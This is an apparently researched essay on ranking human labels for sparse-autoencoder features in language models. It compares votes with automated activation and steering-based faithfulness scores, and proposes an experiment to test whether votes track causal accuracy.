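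### Where scores and votes go wrong differently

Like votes, automated scores don't reflect a feature's effect on the output, and they often fail to catch labels that are too broad. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) notes that fuzzing and detection penalise labels that are too narrow but can give high scores to labels that are slightly too broad.

Fluency is a bigger risk for votes than for fuzzing scores, because a polished label can raise a fuzzing score only by changing the scorer's answers. Plausible explanations can sway language models too, but a scorer that answers "yes" more often will also accept more inactive passages, which lowers its balanced accuracy. NLA training may even make explanations less fluent, since the writing in Anthropic's explanations got worse as reconstruction improved.

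Errors in automated scores are also easier to find. Chen could rerun the test with the wrong explanations and see the score drop sharply, and Heap and colleagues could repeat the process on a model that had learned nothing. Nobody can rerun Neuronpedia's old votes with the labels switched or the earlier votes hidden, so there is no way to tell how many of them depended on the explanation's accuracy.

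## Ways of ranking that could reward faithfulness

No single change to a voting page would make votes track faithfulness, because votes diverge from it for several unrelated reasons. For instance, hiding the vote counts stops people from copying each other but doesn't change their shared preference for fluent labels. Each remedy below therefore has to address a particular fault.

### Hidden votes and merged duplicates

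To reduce herding, a site can hide the votes and shuffle the labels until a visitor has chosen, as Music Lab did for its independent group. This requires little more than some programming, but it would help only slightly on a site with as few votes as Neuronpedia. In the earlier example with nine votes, hiding them improved the better label's chances by about one percentage point. Anyone can also easily get around the change by opening a second account to see the counts or by campaigning for a label on a forum.

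Hiding the labels as well would let people form their own opinion first, but they would then submit more near-copies and split the vote. One solution is to let people vote for every label that fits. In the earlier example, the four voters who thought of bananas could then support both "banana" and "bananas", so each would beat "cherry" by four votes to three.

A site could also merge near-copies automatically, which is easier if labels follow a fixed format. Boggust and colleagues developed a format called semantic regexes, in which a label specifies an exact string, the forms of a word, or a category such as colours. When a language model labelled the same feature from different samples of passages, it produced identical labels 33.6% of the time in this format, compared with 12.2% and 0% for two ordinary labelling methods. A label in this format costs about $0.0002 to generate.

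Most pairs still differed, so a site would need another check. It could ask a language model to apply both labels to the same few hundred passages and merge them only if the answers agree. That would keep "mentions of votes and voting" separate from "occurrences of the word 'vote'". The site should count only one vote per person for a merged label, or someone could submit five rewordings of their favourite label and give it five votes.

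### Predictions instead of preferences

A site could test labels instead of asking people which one they like. It could show each person one label and some new passages, without the top-activating examples, and ask which passages activate the feature. The label's score would be the share of correct answers. Persuasive wording would then matter less, because a fluent but misleading label would score badly.

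Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, give the best reason to expect a difference between the two kinds of question. They asked 32 undergraduates to predict what a model would do with movie reviews or records of people's incomes, before and after seeing explanations of its decisions. The students also rated the explanations, but their ratings did not predict how much an explanation helped them work out what the model would do when the input changed. One of the methods they rated highest combined all the others, yet it didn't clearly improve their predictions. With so few students, the study could have missed a modest relationship.

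A newer experiment suggests that ratings may be least reliable when voters are choosing between flawed labels, which is when ratings matter most. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, had 200 people predict how a simulated AI would classify graphs, using highlights that supposedly marked what it relied on. The highlights overlapped with the right region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. People's own ratings were related to their success at predicting only in the 100% group.

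The same experiment shows the limits of prediction tasks. People did worse at 70% than at 100%, but no worse at 55% than at 70%, and the comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlights, only some participants predicted well, and some of those described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. A prediction task might therefore identify a good label but not rank two mediocre ones.

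It would also need many answers. Distinguishing 80% accuracy from 70% takes about 290 answers per label, for 80% power at the usual 5% significance level. Four labels would need 1,160 answers. At five seconds per answer and $15 an hour, the rate Hase and Bansal paid, that is about $24 per feature. A site could afford this only for features that people care about.

Boggust and colleagues tried a variant that gets more information from each person. They gave 24 AI experts a label and asked for three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that shouldn't. The score was the feature's highest activity on the three phrases minus its activity on the near miss. One expert read that a feature responds to "expected to", which "is frequently used to indicate anticipation", and gave as a near miss a sentence about not knowing what "expected to" means. The feature responded strongly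 because it was tracking the phrase, not anticipation. The extra detail made the label sound more informative but misled the expert. The experts did as well or better with the structured labels on 9 of 12 features, but in two cases the structured label was so terse that they gave weak examples.

Prediction tasks have weaknesses too. People who click at random add noise. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), which asked people to predict which image would strongly activate part of a vision model, included occasional attention checks for this reason. The author of a label could also look up the test passages and list their words in the label, so the site should draw new passages for each test. It should also avoid clues like the marked ninth token that Chen found in Neuronpedia's automated tests.

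### Labels that fit many features

If the test passages include some that activate a similar feature instead, a label that fits both features, such as "plural nouns", will no longer score well. This is McCann's discrimination score with people as judges. It takes extra work because someone has to find similar features and collect passages that tell them apart.

McCann also proposes a correction that needs no new judgements, which is to divide a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label. This is much too crude to use in a contest. The label "plural nouns" would lose 99% of its score, even where the other features with that label are in different layers or a different model. An author could escape the penalty by writing "nouns in the plural", which adds no information. The discrimination score is harder to cheat, because rewording a label wouldn't help anyone separate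 the passages.

### Testing labels on altered text

All the remedies so far improve activation accuracy at best. Few studies of labels have tested causal accuracy. Feldhus and Kopf's 2025 survey lists eleven studies that scored descriptions by simulation and only three that used steering.

Features chosen because they are active on the right text can completely fail to have the expected effect on a model's output. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), AI agents searched for features that represent a given concept, such as Portuguese. Four of the agents chose features that were active on Portuguese text, but steering with them produced no Portuguese in any of six test prompts. A page that showed the steered text would have made this failure immediately obvious.

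One of the three steering studies, Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, turns steered text into a score. Their method has four steps:

1. The model continues 50 random snippets of text, writing 30 tokens for each.
2. It does this again with the feature set to different values. For an SAE feature, these are zero and −50, −10, −1, 1, 10 and 50 times the highest activity seen in ordinary text.
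3. A language model reads each continuation and judges whether the concept in the label appears.
4. If R₀ is the share of continuations with the concept when the feature is zero, and R_max is the highest share at any setting, then

faithfulness = max(R_max − R₀, 0) / (1 − R₀).

Suppose a feature is labeled "trouble", and trouble comes up in 10% of the continuations with the feature removed and 46% at the most effective setting. The score is (0.46 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or 0.4. The score would be 1 if some setting produced trouble every time. Boggust and colleagues use the same formula with 10 snippets and multiples of 1, 10 and 100.

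Puri and colleagues compared four ways of labelling features of an SAE for Gemma-2-2B. In the table, clarity measures how well texts written from the label activate the feature, and purity measures how far the feature's strongest activity is limited to the labelled concept.

| Source of the label | Clarity | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Distinctive words from top passages | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
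| Tokens the feature promotes | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Puri and colleagues' own labels, from top passages | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

Labels that better described a feature's activity were no better at describing its effects, and the promoted tokens scored highest on faithfulness despite having the lowest clarity. This agrees with what Gur-Arieh and colleagues found. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because Puri and colleagues ran the faithfulness test only on labels that had reached 0.5 on clarity and on another activity measure, so the averages may cover different features. A site should drop that requirement, because it could exclude a label that describes only a feature's effects from the faithfulness test, even though the label would pass.

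Label writers could also exploit the formula, because it takes the best result from several settings, so chance variation inflates a label's score. If a feature had no effect and its label were vague enough to fit 30% of ordinary text, the label would still average about 0.12 with Puri and colleagues' settings and about 0.19 with those of Boggust and colleagues, assuming the continuations vary independently. The real averages in the table are not much higher. A site could fix this by using half of the snippets to choose the setting and the other half to calculate the score.

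The steering settings are a problem because they go up to 50 times the feature's normal maximum. Puri and colleagues acknowledge that they don't check whether the steered text still makes sense, and that their score misses features whose role is to suppress a concept. The score can also barely rank rival labels for single neurons, because their average scores were only between 0.01 and 0.03.

The full set of FADE tests cost about three cents per feature, so cost is not the obstacle. Because rival labels for one feature can share the same steered texts, each additional label adds only the cost of judging those texts against it.

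People could do the judging instead, using the matching test from Gur-Arieh and colleagues. Each of its three sets of steered text has 12 short passages, so a person could read them all in a few minutes. Label writers might then list in their labels every word the feature promotes, so a length limit would help. The site should also pick the passages at random, since a striking example chosen by a label's supporter would bring back the persuasion problem.

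### Four labels for one feature

Puri and colleagues give four labels for a feature that responds to "trouble", especially in phrases like "into trouble", and makes the model write about trouble. They report that the labels built from words, C and D below, did much better on faithfulness, while label B did better on clarity. The numbers in this table, including the 20 votes, are invented to match that pattern.

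| Label | Votes | Activation accuracy | Causal accuracy | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. References to problematic situations or conflicts that cause trouble | 9 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| B. "Into" and "trouble", indicating situations leading to a problem | 6 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| C. Trouble | 3 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| D. Troubles, difficulties, problems, troublesome, mischief | 2 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

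A different label scores highest in each column. Voters prefer A, which reads like a proper description. B best predicts when the feature is active, and D best predicts what it does. The combined score is the square root of the product of activation accuracy and causal accuracy, so a label that does very badly on either one scores low. The plain word "trouble" has the highest combined score.

C's win doesn't depend on this exact formula, because C also wins with a weighted average that gives activation accuracy between 29% and 62% of the weight. But if the site averages the combined score with each label's share of the votes, A returns to the top with 0.39, ahead of B with 0.38 and C with 0.37. Votes would do less damage if the site used them only to break ties between labels that the tests can't distinguish.

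A combined rule can also be gamed, or just go wrong, if one of its parts is weak. Puri and colleagues examined labels for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by the research group Transluce, which had trained its labelling model on labels with high simulation scores. The top tenth by that score were only slightly better than average on clarity and were worse on purity. One label, about names such as "Bryson" and "Brianna", had a simulation score of 0.77 although the feature was also active on the word "is" and on some computer code. If a site used this score to measure activation accuracy, people writing labels for the site would learn to write ones like this.

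A simpler option is to replace the single contest with two, one for what the feature responds to and one for what it promotes. The page could display both results. B would win the first and D the second. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' results support showing both, since joining the descriptions from different methods gave the best scores on their output test. Readers would have slightly more to read, but they would no longer mistake a description of the input for a prediction about the output.

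### An experiment that would answer the question

None of this shows what real voters would choose. A direct test could take 200 features with four labels each, and assign voters at random to one of three conditions:

- **Hidden votes.** Voters see the labels in random order, with the top-activating examples.
- **Visible votes.** They also see how earlier voters in their group voted.
- **Visible votes and interventions.** They also see text that the model wrote with the feature amplified and with it removed.

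Each condition would have four separate groups, like the worlds in Music Lab, so that the researchers could see how often the same label wins in more than one group. With 20 votes per feature in each group, the experiment would need 48,000 votes, nearly a hundred times as many as Neuronpedia's game had recorded at the last public count. If each person spent a minute on each of 40 features, the voting would take 1,200 people and 800 hours in total, which would cost $12,000 at $15 an hour.

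The researchers should choose the causal test before anyone votes, because the choice of intervention can change the result. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports that removing a single feature rarely changed behaviour that the feature was known to affect, while steering it up and down revealed more. So the test should include steering in both directions, and a label shouldn't be penalised heavily if removing its feature has no effect. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) adds a useful control for the SAE's reconstruction error, a run in which the SAE rebuilds the model's state without any edit.

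The plan should also specify several steering strengths within each feature's normal range and a rule for discarding broken text. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026), some features had effects that grew steadily with steering strength, others had no effect until a sudden jump, and some had barely any effect. Researchers can't use features with no measurable effect to tell good labels from bad ones, so they should report how many they left out.

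Judges who don't know the votes would then match each label to the steered text. This test must use different prompts from the ones shown to voters in the third condition. Otherwise those voters would have already seen the answers, and a better result would show only that they had read them.

The main result would be the correlation between a label's vote share and its causal accuracy, with both measured relative to the other labels for the same feature. This adjustment is necessary because some features are easy to steer, which raises the scores of all their labels. To detect a correlation r with 80% power at the 5% level, the number of independent explanations needed is about

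n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / arctanh r)² + 3.

For r = 0.2, the required sample size is 194. The four labels for one feature are not independent, because voting for one means not voting for the others, so it is safer to count only one label per feature. The design therefore uses 200 features rather than 50.

Noisy measurements would raise the number of features needed. If half of the variation in vote share and 30% of the variation in causal scores were noise, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as 0.12, and detecting it would take about 560 features. A pilot study could measure the noise first.

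Two additions would help separate the competing views. Before the vote, people who aren't voting would rate how convincing each label sounds without seeing any passages. An automated scorer would also rank the labels using the same evidence the voters see, once with the intervention results and once without.

| Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| With votes hidden, vote share follows how convincing a label sounds but not its causal accuracy | Votes reward plausibility |
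| With votes hidden, winners do clearly better on the causal test than labels picked at random | Votes are a usable filter |
| Voters and the automated scorer choose equally faithful winners, and both improve when they get intervention results | The missing evidence is the problem, not voting |
| Groups that see votes disagree on the winner more often than groups that don't | Early votes decide many contests |

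More than one of these could be true. For example, voters might reliably reject the worst label but choose among the other three by fluency. With 194 explanations, an observed correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.14 and 0.14. That result would show that votes are not a good guide to causal accuracy, but they could still be a very weak one.
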